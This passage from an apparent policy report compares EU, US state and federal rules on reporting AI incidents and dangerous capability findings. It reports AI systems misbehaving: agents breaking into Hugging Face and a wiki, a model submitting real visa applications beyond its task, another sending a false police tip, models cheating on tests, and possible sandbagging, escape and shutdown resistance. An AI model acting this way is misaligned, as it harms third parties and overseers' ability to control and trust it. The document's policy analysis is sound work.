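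A Commission official took the opposite view, saying the Act could apply if a model escapes from its test environment and this affects the EU market, according to Euronews reporting that Hardwareluxx summarises. The Act's preamble gives this view some support. It refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and says that models with systemic risk should always have to meet the relevant obligations, even though it would exempt some other models that companies use only internally. Courts can use a preamble to interpret a law, but it cannot override the law's articles.

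The Hugging Face case may not settle the matter, because it also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Testing a released model is harder to describe as research before release. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The experts' reading seems stronger for an unreleased model, since the Act's binding text excludes research before release. If a court agreed, a developer could delay its EU reporting duties by delaying the release.

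The US state laws avoid this problem because they apply as soon as a developer starts training a large enough model. Their incident forms include a question about whether the event was associated with internal use. But the laws require reports only for incidents involving injury, catastrophe or a particular kind of deception. Suppose an unreleased model breaks into a small firm's computers, copies its customer list and openly records everything it did. The EU Act may not apply because the model is not on the market, and the state laws would not require a report because nobody was injured or deceived.

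### Enforcement by the end of 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By 1 September, it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, according to ABC Color. It had also demanded details from OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents because it considered the information they had volunteered insufficient. When it confirmed OpenAI's report about the wiki, it had not announced any enforcement action over that case.

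A regulator's request for information can obtain evaluation results that no incident report would contain, but the answer may be incomplete, as DuPont's was when EPA asked about PFOA. The AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider for supplying incomplete information, but the Commission must first find out that something is missing. Outside researchers, rather than the AI Office or OpenAI's own monitoring, found the agents on the German wiki.

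In November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving models with systemic risk, and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Its September 2025 draft guidance covers a separate duty under Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to notify national authorities of serious incidents, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains.

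New York opened its portal for AI developers on 10 November 2026. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) says large developers must register there by 1 January 2027, when the duty to report incidents within 72 hours also begins. It also says members of the public will be able to report suspected incidents. The office that runs the portal can pass reports to other authorities and must publish an annual summary, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit.

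California has taken the most aggressive action, though under older laws. On 16 November, its attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. These general laws let the state punish a company after an attack but don't provide it with regular reports beforehand.

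It is harder to tell whether SB 53 itself is working. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. Governor Newsom has since ordered state agencies to recommend ways to widen the list of reportable incidents, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also give the legislature and the governor an annual, anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the office still holds the view it took in August, the first summary will not include the Hugging Face attack.

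## Proposals to make dangerous capability findings reportable

For about a year, until January 2025, the US government required AI developers to hand over test results for their most powerful models, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Researchers and members of Congress have proposed other ways to report such findings. The proposals differ on who should receive the findings, how dangerous a finding must be to require a report, and when the reporting deadline should start to run.

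### Every test result, once a quarter

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required the Department of Commerce to collect information "on an ongoing basis" from companies developing *dual-use foundation models*, meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The requirement initially covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure California later adopted, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences.

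Each company had to report how its model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The order mentioned tests of whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, exploit software flaws, or copy itself. It covered models even if their safeguards kept ordinary users from using these abilities.

The size of the model triggered reporting, so a company had to report reassuring results as well as alarming ones. Car makers report their complaint counts on the same principle. But the order did not itself require a company to test its model, and it gave no number of days for reporting.

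In January 2024 the White House said that Commerce was using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, to obtain the results. That September, Commerce proposed that any company training such a model, or planning to within six months, notify it after each quarter. Commerce would then send questions, including some about red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Commerce thought no more than 15 companies would have to report.

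This schedule would have been slow. In the earlier example, evaluators obtain the hacking result on 12 January, and the notification for the first quarter would be due on 15 April. If Commerce sent its questions that day, the answers would be due on 15 May, 123 days after the test.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and Commerce never issued a final rule. The duty rested on a presidential order, so he could end it without a vote in Congress.

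### Who should receive the warning

If a model can find flaws in the software that runs hospital infusion pumps, the pumps' manufacturers most need to know, and the Department of Commerce is not an obvious source for that warning. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers, outside researchers and government testers send evidence of dangerous capabilities to a *coordinator* in the US government. The coordinator would decide which reports matter and forward them to *defenders*, the agencies and companies that can analyse the danger and prepare for it.

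These proposals are based on a practice in cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a software flaw commonly tells the manufacturer in private and allows it time to issue a fix. The comparison is imperfect because defenders cannot fix a capability in someone else's model, whereas a software flaw is of little use to an attacker once customers have installed the fix. Defenders can only make the capability less useful, for example by repairing the software flaws the model could find or by screening orders for synthetic DNA more strictly. They may have little time to do this, because other companies' models may soon have the same capability. A report that arrives after the model's release is much less useful to them.

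Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report to each other as well as to the government, because a rival with a similar model may not have thought of the same test. Suppose one company finds that its model gives dangerous advice about viruses only when the user poses as a technician with a failed experiment. Other companies could check their own models the same week. They would need only the test method, while a government biologist might need to read the advice itself. Kolt and colleagues describe both a voluntary and a mandatory version.

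A voluntary version of such reporting partly exists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* calls for timely notice to whoever can act on the information. Members of the Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Voluntary sharing should work best for findings that a company can share with little disadvantage to itself. It is less likely to work for a finding that would delay the company's next release, the position Boeing was in with its simulator result.

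### Results before and after safeguards

A developer usually trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters that block some of the rest. Its test results therefore depend on whether these safeguards are in place. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that governments need both sets of results because either can mislead without the other. These invented success rates on a hacking test show why:

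| Model | Before safeguards | After safeguards | What the pair of results suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4% | 3% | The model is not much use to hackers, even if someone removes the safeguards |
| Y | 60% | 3% | The model is safe only while its safeguards work and nobody steals its weights |
| Z | 60% | 45% | The model is dangerous as released |

A regulator that saw only the results after safeguards would treat X and Y alike, and might not ask how well Y's developer protects its weights. If it saw only the results before safeguards, it could not tell Y from Z, and might delay a product that was reasonably safe to release.

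Bowen and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had disclosed and found that they rarely tested models both with and without safeguards. The companies also used different methods and often described the results too vaguely to inform policy. The paper recommends that the law require developers to test both versions using standard methods and give the results to approved government bodies. Without standard methods, a developer could get a low score before safeguards by giving the model poor tools.

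The paper focuses more on what to report than on when. Results from before safeguards are added usually come first, sometimes months before release, so a rule requiring results from before and after to be reported together could delay the more alarming ones. A phased duty like those in cybersecurity law would avoid this by letting the developer report the first results immediately and add the second later.

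### Near misses and incidents inside the company

Other proposals would still make incidents the trigger for reporting but define them more broadly. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, recommended that mandatory reporting cover both near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The second change would settle the argument over whether the EU Act applies to models that a company has not released.

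GovAI's other recommendations include requiring developers, after an incident, to preserve specified data, plan how to fix what failed, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Independent investigators would examine the more serious cases. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company that runs it. The agents on the German wiki identified themselves as OpenAI systems, but agents in other incidents may not identify themselves.

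A case that Anthropic disclosed in October shows what a wider definition would add. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the company asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and nobody was harmed, so the case falls far short of the injury or catastrophe that most of the states' definition requires.

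Federal agencies have since adopted a broader definition in voluntary guidance. A *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not this affects anyone outside the company. A *control near miss* is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. A White House task force has also said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and in October it put an official in charge of designing the process. Congress has not required this disclosure by law.

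Even an immediate deadline does little about an incident the company has not noticed. Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company did not detect this until late September and told the police in early October. A deadline that started at detection would have covered only the last few days of a delay of more than two months. GovAI's recommendations on preserving data and tracing agents might shorten the time before detection.

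None of this makes a capability reportable, because Wei and Heim's definition of a near miss still requires an event. A model that breaks into a copy of a company's network and goes no further has not come close to harming anyone, so the break-in is not a near miss.

### Seven days to report a capability

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477, in the U.S. House of Representatives in June. Despite its title, it would require developers to report some capabilities. A developer would have seven days from when it knows, or reasonably believes, that "reportable activity" has occurred. The bill lists seven categories:

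| Category | What it covers | Could an ordinary test result be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access | Sometimes |
| B | Theft of model weights, credible attempts at theft, or signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights elsewhere | Sometimes |
| C | Capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure | Yes |
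| D | Evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can greatly speed up or automate AI research | Only if the model was unprompted |
| E | Capabilities that could help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | Yes |
| F | Incidents or harms that were reasonably likely and that only luck prevented | Only if something nearly went wrong |
| G | Anything else that Commerce adds by regulation | Depends on the regulation |

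Categories C and E require a capability that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety, but not an attack, an injury or a released model. This requirement resembles the substantial-risk test in US chemical law. If the hacking result of 12 January met the requirement, the developer would have to report it by 19 January. Under California's law, the result might appear in a summary in April.

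Category E suits evaluations that compare two groups of people. In an invented example, 14 of 40 volunteers complete a difficult laboratory task with a model's help, and only 6 of 40 do so with an internet search. If the model made no difference, 14 or more of the 20 successes would fall in the group that used it about one time in 29. That is fairly good evidence that the model helps. The developer still has to decide what the result implies about weapons, because evaluators generally use a harmless task as a stand-in. The bill doesn't specify how closely the stand-in must resemble the real task.

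The word "unprompted" in Category D could exclude most tests of what a model can do without detailed human guidance, even though Moran presumably wanted evidence of this. Evaluators normally give a model instructions, so a model that automates a month of AI research when asked to may not have done it "unprompted".

Category A has a narrower exemption for evaluations than California does. A developer does not have to report behaviour that it provoked solely through an evaluation designed to provoke it, as long as the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in production. California exempts all behaviour provoked this way, whatever it indicates about production. Category A's rule is better, but it gives a developer that would prefer not to report a reason to keep its tests artificial, because more realistic tests indicate more about how the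 model would behave in production.

Category F does not count an incident as a near miss if the developer's own safeguards stopped it. If an agent tries to break into a bank and fails because the bank's server is down, the developer must report it. Aviation regulators would want to know when two of three safeguards fail, even if the third works. Category F does not apply when a developer's third safeguard stops the agent in this way, although category A might.

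The bill would give Commerce better means of checking than EPA had with DuPont. Each report would have to include the date, or approximate period, when the developer discovered the information. Commerce could inspect records and issue subpoenas. It could also fine a developer up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, so a report 30 days late could cost the developer up to $60 million.

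Developers would have to report faster if the activity posed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, and Commerce would then have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders. Moran's announcement, in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, lists evidence that a model can improve itself among the cases that call for notice within 48 hours. The bill's text does not single out such evidence, and it gives Commerce 30 days when a report involves no imminent or continuing risk.

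### When does a capability "occur"?

The seven days start when a developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity "has occurred". This works for a theft or an escape, which happens on a particular day, but a model may acquire a capability gradually during training, months before anyone tests for it, and may show it only when someone supplies better tools.

A reluctant developer could argue that a capability to attack power stations has not "occurred" until the model attacks one. That argument would probably fail, because categories C and E would then add almost nothing to a rule about attacks. The bill also calls for each report to describe the relevant "incident, behavior, or capability". But even an argument that would lose in court may be enough for a company facing a difficult release decision to justify waiting for its lawyers.

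The wording is harder to apply when a capability grows. Suppose a developer reports in March that its model succeeds at 30% of attacks on a test network. In May a new set of tools raises this to 50%, and in July a new version of the model reaches 70%. The bill requires supplemental reports when more material information about the reported activity becomes available, which probably covers the May result. It is less clear whether the new version needs a fresh report within seven days. The nuclear rule for reactor models avoids this problem by stating how large a change has to be and what to measure it from.

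A clearer trigger would separate incidents from capabilities. A developer would report within seven days of reasonably believing either that a listed incident has occurred or that a covered model has a listed capability. It would report again when new evidence materially raised its estimate of that capability.

The bill also applies only to models that Commerce has designated, using thresholds it must set within 180 days of enactment, so no reporting deadline can start until a model is covered. A general rule, such as one based on computing power, could cover a new model from the start. If Commerce designated models one at a time, a developer could find a dangerous capability in a model unknown to Commerce and have no duty to report it. Thresholds based on capability would raise a similar difficulty, because the developer would have to evaluate the model to learn whether the duty to report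 evaluations applied.

### Independent verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It takes most of its reporting terms from the state laws, including New York's 72-hour deadline, which runs from a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred.

The bill's definition of an incident is broader than the states'. Theft of a model's weights would count even if it led to no injury, and so would loss of control of a model. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but the attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify. Neither the bill's definition of an incident nor the states' covers dangerous capabilities.

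Evaluation results would reach the government more slowly, through the same two kinds of document that California requires. Developers would publish a report when they release a model, though they would also have to send an unredacted copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Large developers would also submit a summary of the risks from internal use, every three months by default.

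The bill's main addition is a licensed *independent verification organisation*, or verifier. A developer would have to retain one if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would assess whether the developer's precautions were adequate, including those for models used only by the developer's staff. At least once every six months, it would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first.

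Between these reports, new information or "emergent model capabilities" could require the verifier to send a supplemental report. The report would be due within seven days of the verifier determining that its earlier approval was no longer valid, its recommended corrective steps would no longer be enough, or something the developer had told the government was no longer accurate. If the verifier made that determination on 1 June, the Under Secretary would have the report by 8 June, and the developer would have to tell the government what it intended to do by 29 June at the latest. For an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have at most 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

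This is the closest the bill comes to an expedited report of a test finding. As in FDA's drug-trial rule, the deadline runs from a determination, but here a verifier makes it rather than the company that wants to sell the product. The verifier has less reason to delay than the developer, although the developer pays the verifier.

The verifier would report a capability only if that capability made the existing precautions inadequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. If a model were very good at both hacking and repairing software, a verifier might decide that the benefits were greater, and the finding would then wait for the next regular report. EPA, by contrast, tells chemical companies not to consider economic benefits when they decide whether to report a risk.

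The verifier also has to find out about the capability. The bill requires a developer to give the verifier access to records and staff on request, but doesn't clearly require the developer to volunteer a worrying result. An employee could report the result through the bill's confidential channel, which accepts incident reports from the public. But the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill omits the whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft, so the employee could lose her job for reporting.

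Verifiers would take a long time to start work. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 August 2027 to write the licensing rules. Even if the first licence were issued that day, developers would have until 28 August 2028 to retain a verifier, and the first regular report might not arrive until February 2029.

### Both bills lapse in January

The House referred both bills to its Energy and Commerce Committee. The legislation tracker LegiScan lists Moran as the only sponsor of H.R. 9477 in *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Its *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists six sponsors from both parties for that bill. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could be in a package for a December floor vote, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

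Neither bill had become law by early December. Both will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose work in which AI systems help build new models. These changes would bring the act closer to category D of Moran's bill. Obernolte had not agreed to them. Moran will co-chair a new House caucus that plans to help write AI bills.

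The rewrite also affects what states can do. The July version would stop them from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Under that version, California probably could not have adopted a deadline for reporting capability findings, even though the federal bill sets none for developers. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though she had not released the full text by the end of that month. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects pressure for a law on frontier models but thinks divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain.

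### The case of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. The framework's April 2025 version defines this level by abilities such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Reuters reported that the company had also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

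OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected organisations on 3 September. It limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios. None of the proposed rules was in force. If all of them had been, and each had covered Astra, these reports would have been due:

| Duty | What starts the clock | Report due | Compared with the release |
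|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's 2024 proposal | The end of the quarter | Notification by 15 October, test results up to 30 days after Commerce asks | At least 6 weeks after |
| H.R. 9477, if OpenAI held a reasonable belief by 7 August | That belief | 14 August | 20 days before |
| H.R. 9477, if only the classification of 1 September counts | The classification | 8 September | 5 days after |
| FRONTIER Act, incident report | An incident | Not required for the capability | – |
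| FRONTIER Act, published test results | The release | 3 September | Same day |
| FRONTIER Act, internal-use summary | A three-month schedule (here, calendar quarters) | 30 September | 27 days after |
| FRONTIER Act, supplemental report | The verifier's determination | 14 August if it came on 7 August, 8 September if on 1 September | 20 days before or 5 days after |

The due date under H.R. 9477 depends on what OpenAI had to believe about Astra. If it had to believe that Astra was Critical, being unable to rule this out would not have been enough to start the seven-day period. OpenAI could then have said on 7 August that it did not yet believe Astra was Critical, and the seven days would have started on 1 September.

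But category C requires only a capability that could materially help cyberattacks and could pose serious risks, regardless of OpenAI's levels. High, the level below Critical in OpenAI's framework, already describes a model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, so a company deciding between the two has probably met category C either way. The report would then have been due by 14 August, and possibly earlier, since OpenAI's staff must have seen worrying results before the company's announcement.

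The verifier's report is harder to predict. OpenAI's decision to pause some internal work suggests that its earlier precautions were inadequate for Astra, and a verifier could have reached the same conclusion that day. The verifier could also have decided that the new controls solved the problem and waited until its next regular report to include the capability.

OpenAI announced the finding itself, so a report on 14 August would mainly have added detail. But a coordinator of the kind O'Brien and colleagues propose could have used that detail to tell software makers which kinds of flaw Astra was best at finding. They would then have had almost three weeks to look for those flaws before the first customers received the model.

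## Objections to reporting capability findings, and the replies

No US law requires the kind of seven-day report that H.R. 9477 would have required for Astra, and trade associations have opposed even much slower reporting requirements. In October 2024, several objected to Commerce's proposal for quarterly reports. Others wrote to New York's governor and California's legislators about the state bills. Researchers who want more reporting have also raised difficulties, some of which are harder to answer.

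### Test results are uncertain

SIIA's *RIN 0694-AJ55, Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a comment from a trade association for software and information companies, describes the science of dangerous capability evaluations as still in its early stages. It calls the usual benchmarks imperfect proxies with some risk of gaming. SIIA asked only that Commerce refine its questions over time.

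*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes a stronger case against relying on these results. It lists what evaluators have to assume before they can call a model safe: that they have thought of every way the model could cause harm, that any dangerous model would be able to do the task they test, and that they have got the model to perform at its best. The last assumption is hard to establish if a model can deliberately underperform. Barnett and Thiergart think that many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified.

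The choice of test can also reverse a finding. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, tested four older models in two ways. They first asked questions that measure dangerous chemistry knowledge but are too mild to set off a model's safeguards. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied. To show how a regulator might read the scores, they set thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they describe as arbitrary.

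| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it complied with | Over the knowledge threshold? | Over the compliance threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% | No | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% | No | No |

If a law used the knowledge score as its trigger, OpenAI would have had to report both o1 and GPT-4o, but with the compliance score it would have had to report only GPT-4o. Neither score shows whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

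The main reply is that reporting a finding requires less certainty than halting a release. A chemical company has to report a worrying rat study before anyone has proved that the chemical harms people, and an AI developer could likewise send both of o1's scores and explain how it got them. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. They also want development to stop if the justifications are inadequate, which goes much further than a reporting duty.

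The uncertainty also depends on the result. If a model fails to break into a test network, the evaluators may have given it poor tools. If it succeeds, they know it can break into that network with those tools, but not whether a real network would be harder. Weak testing therefore mostly leads developers to report too little. But an unrealistic task can lead them to report too much, because a model may complete it and still be unable to carry out the real attack it is meant to represent.

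Chance produces false alarms too. Suppose a developer tests a model for 40 dangerous abilities, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The developer would expect two false alarms per model and, if the tests were independent, would have about an 87% chance of at least one. Repeating the tests that raised alarms would remove most of the false ones. A chemical company may need two years to repeat a rat study, but an AI developer can often repeat an automated hacking test within a seven-day deadline. The developer could not repeat a study with human volunteers that quickly, and repeating a badly designed test does not correct it.

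Companies also worry that deadlines will expire before they know the facts. In a joint letter on SB 53, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that the 15-day limit left no allowance for an investigation. But SB 53 lets a developer amend its report later, and H.R. 9477 would require Commerce to design its rules to accommodate reports with incomplete facts.

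These replies justify asking developers for uncertain results, but not fining them heavily for misjudging whether a result is reportable. Under H.R. 9477, a developer that decided a borderline score was not reportable could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day if Commerce disagreed. A better rule would let developers report borderline results in a regular summary, as the nuclear rule does with temperature changes below 50°F, and reserve large fines for developers that conceal a clear result.

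### Too many reports

Commerce estimated that its quarterly reports would take companies 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. SIIA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) all called this too low, though none offered another figure. The Chamber pointed out that a report would need work from the teams that manage computing, build models, test them, forecast demand and give legal advice. If the true figure were ten times Commerce's, each company would spend about 3,300 hours a year, the work of roughly two full-time employees, which is a modest cost for a company that can afford to train such a model.

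The burden on the government is a more serious problem. CCIA doubted that Commerce could review so much information every quarter, and SIIA warned that an "overwhelming volume of data" could make the information less valuable. The drug-trial audit by Jarow and colleagues shows that this can happen, since it found that only 14% of reports were informative.

The comparison with drug trials fails, however, because the regulator would receive far fewer reports. Fifteen companies filing once a quarter would send 60 notifications a year, fewer than Jarow's office at FDA received on an average working day. The length of each report could be a bigger problem than the number. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an advocacy group, asked the Commerce Department to require the raw data from red-team tests, along with anomalous results and anonymised profiles of the testers. Such data would help an expert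 check a company's conclusions, but a small office could not read thousands of transcripts every quarter.

A duty to report bad behaviour could produce far more reports than a duty to report capabilities. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Suppose a developer runs 2,000 ordinary programming tests a week, and the model tries to get around a restriction in 3% of them. Category A of H.R. 9477 covers attempts to circumvent safeguards and exempts only tests designed to provoke them. The developer might therefore have to report 60 attempts a week, or more than 3,000 a year, but it would only occasionally discover that a model had become able to attack power stations.

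The trade associations proposed less frequent reports. SIIA and CCIA preferred one or two a year, and the Chamber wanted one. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer follow-up questions instead of 30. On an annual schedule, an alarming result could go unreported for almost a year.

Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thought quarterly reports would generally be enough if Commerce could also request one between scheduled reports. It cited press accounts of a developer that gave its safety team nine days to test a model before release. After further review, the team decided that the model was unsafe, though employees disagreed about the reason. A quarterly report filed on release day would have contained the wrong conclusion. The Future of Life Institute asked that developers report unforeseen behaviour to Commerce within a week of discovering it.

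CCIA more usefully suggested letting a company that had already described a model simply confirm that nothing had changed. Commerce's proposal partly addressed this. According to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, a company's reporting duty would have ended after seven quarterly reports with nothing new.

Arnold and Llerena would select reports by how much they are likely to change the government's understanding of a risk, and would let officials stop requiring reports of a type of event once they understood it well. For the 3,000 attempts, officials would receive a quarterly count, with an expedited report only if the model tried something new or the rate rose sharply. FDA's drug-trial rule treats known reactions similarly. With that change, the concern that officials would receive too many reports is a weak argument against reporting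 capabilities.

### Developers that choose not to test

Requiring a company to report what it knows gives it a reason to find out less, as Arnold and Llerena warned about duties tied to risk assessments. A careful developer that tests for 40 dangerous abilities and finds three has to report them, and may then appear less safe than a careless developer that tests for none and so has nothing to report.

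Competition adds to the pressure to shorten safety testing. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill, describes a company that spends six months testing a model and loses customers to a rival that spends three. Next time, the first company tests for only three months. Bores says developers are already shortening their safety evaluations.

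The incentive not to test is weaker for some abilities than for others. A developer that sells a programming assistant wants to know how well it finds software flaws, because customers will pay for that skill. Few customers will pay for help with nerve agents, so a developer that stopped testing for chemical weapons would lose little business and avoid an awkward report.

The most direct remedy is to require tests. A law could list abilities and require developers to test for them before adding safeguards. It could also set a minimum effort, such as a number of attempts and a standard set of tools. Developers would have to report every result, and skipping a test would be a violation. Arnold and Llerena favour minimum requirements of this kind.

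OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that the government run some of the tests. Under its plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, would have to examine the most capable models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI could not block a release and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could stop or reverse a release if the model failed.

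Even OpenAI's version would help with reporting, because CAISI would see its own results without depending on the developer to send them. But a test just before release would come too late for a model that staff had already been using for months. Required tests also need agreed methods, and Khan notes that these do not yet exist even for cyber and biological capabilities. A developer might also run only the required tests and miss any danger that the drafters of the list hadn't thought of.

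The other common proposal is a safe harbour, since developers have less reason to avoid testing if they expect no punishment for what the tests reveal. EPA's 1991 audit programme brought in many overdue studies by reducing penalties, though DuPont's PFOA studies were not among them. But as in Boeing's case, legal protection cannot remove the cost of a delayed release.

Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. This would work better in an industry with hundreds of companies. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so officials could often guess which one had sent a report. If they couldn't, they would not know which model had the problem.

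An AI law could also borrow the diligence standard from US consumer-product law and treat a developer as knowing what it would have learned from tests most other developers run. The objection is right about a reporting duty on its own, so a law that requires reports should also require at least some testing.

### Leaks of dangerous details and trade secrets

A useful report on a dangerous capability might contain the exact questions that lead a model to give advice about viruses. A government office that collected such reports from every developer would hold some of the most dangerous details about all their models, which would give foreign spies a strong reason to break in.

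In their letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies warned that the law could make people less safe unless the state's emergency office protected the summaries it receives. SIIA objected to the U.S. Commerce Department's proposal to have sensitive material sent by email. If a sender encrypts a file and emails the password separately, an intruder who gets into the recipient's inbox has both. SIIA wanted the department to keep the information on an isolated system, with tight limits on who could open or copy it.

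Confidentiality rules address part of this problem. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law, and requires the emergency office to restrict reports about internal use to staff who need them. H.R. 9477 would exempt reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act and similar state and local laws. A company would not lose trade secret protection or the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice by submitting a report. Commerce would have 180 days to set up procedures to prevent unauthorised disclosure.

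A legal exemption from disclosure does not stop hackers or careless officials from exposing a report. California required charities to give the state the names of their major donors, which it was supposed to keep confidential. During a lawsuit over the rule, one charity found that the attorney general's office had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential donor forms on its website.

It would be safer for an expedited report to state only that a model gives dangerous advice about viruses, how often it does so, and what kind of prompting produces the advice. The exact prompts and answers could stay on the developer's computers, where cleared officials could read them. The developer already has to protect this material, along with model weights that would be far more valuable to a thief. The rate of dangerous answers also reveals little about how a company trained its model, so it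 rarely exposes a trade secret.

The companies would go further and let developers leave out confidential information without justifying each omission. Khan objects that the categories in OpenAI's similar proposal, such as security and proprietary information, are broad enough to cover almost anything. She recommends that developers file an unredacted version with the regulator so that officials can check whether the public version is complete.

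Secrecy can also do harm, because hospitals can't repair a flaw they were never warned about. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict agencies from sharing what they learn from reports on companies' internal use of AI, since those reports may contain the information most relevant to national security. The risk of leaks is a good reason to limit what an expedited report contains, but not to withhold the finding from the government.

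### Reports as evidence against the company

A developer that reports a dangerous capability creates a dated record that it knew of the danger. If a criminal later uses the model to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers could seek that record as evidence against the developer. Fear of this could lead a developer to write vague reports or have its lawyers argue that nothing was reportable.

H.R. 9477, the bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives, responds with broad limits on how anyone can use a report:

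- Nobody may use the report as evidence, or demand it through legal discovery, in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that sent it. The same applies to material that the developer created solely to prepare the report.
- No federal, state or local government may use the submitted information to regulate the developer or to take enforcement action against it.
- Commerce may share the information with other agencies, including the intelligence services and the police, but the same limits apply to them.

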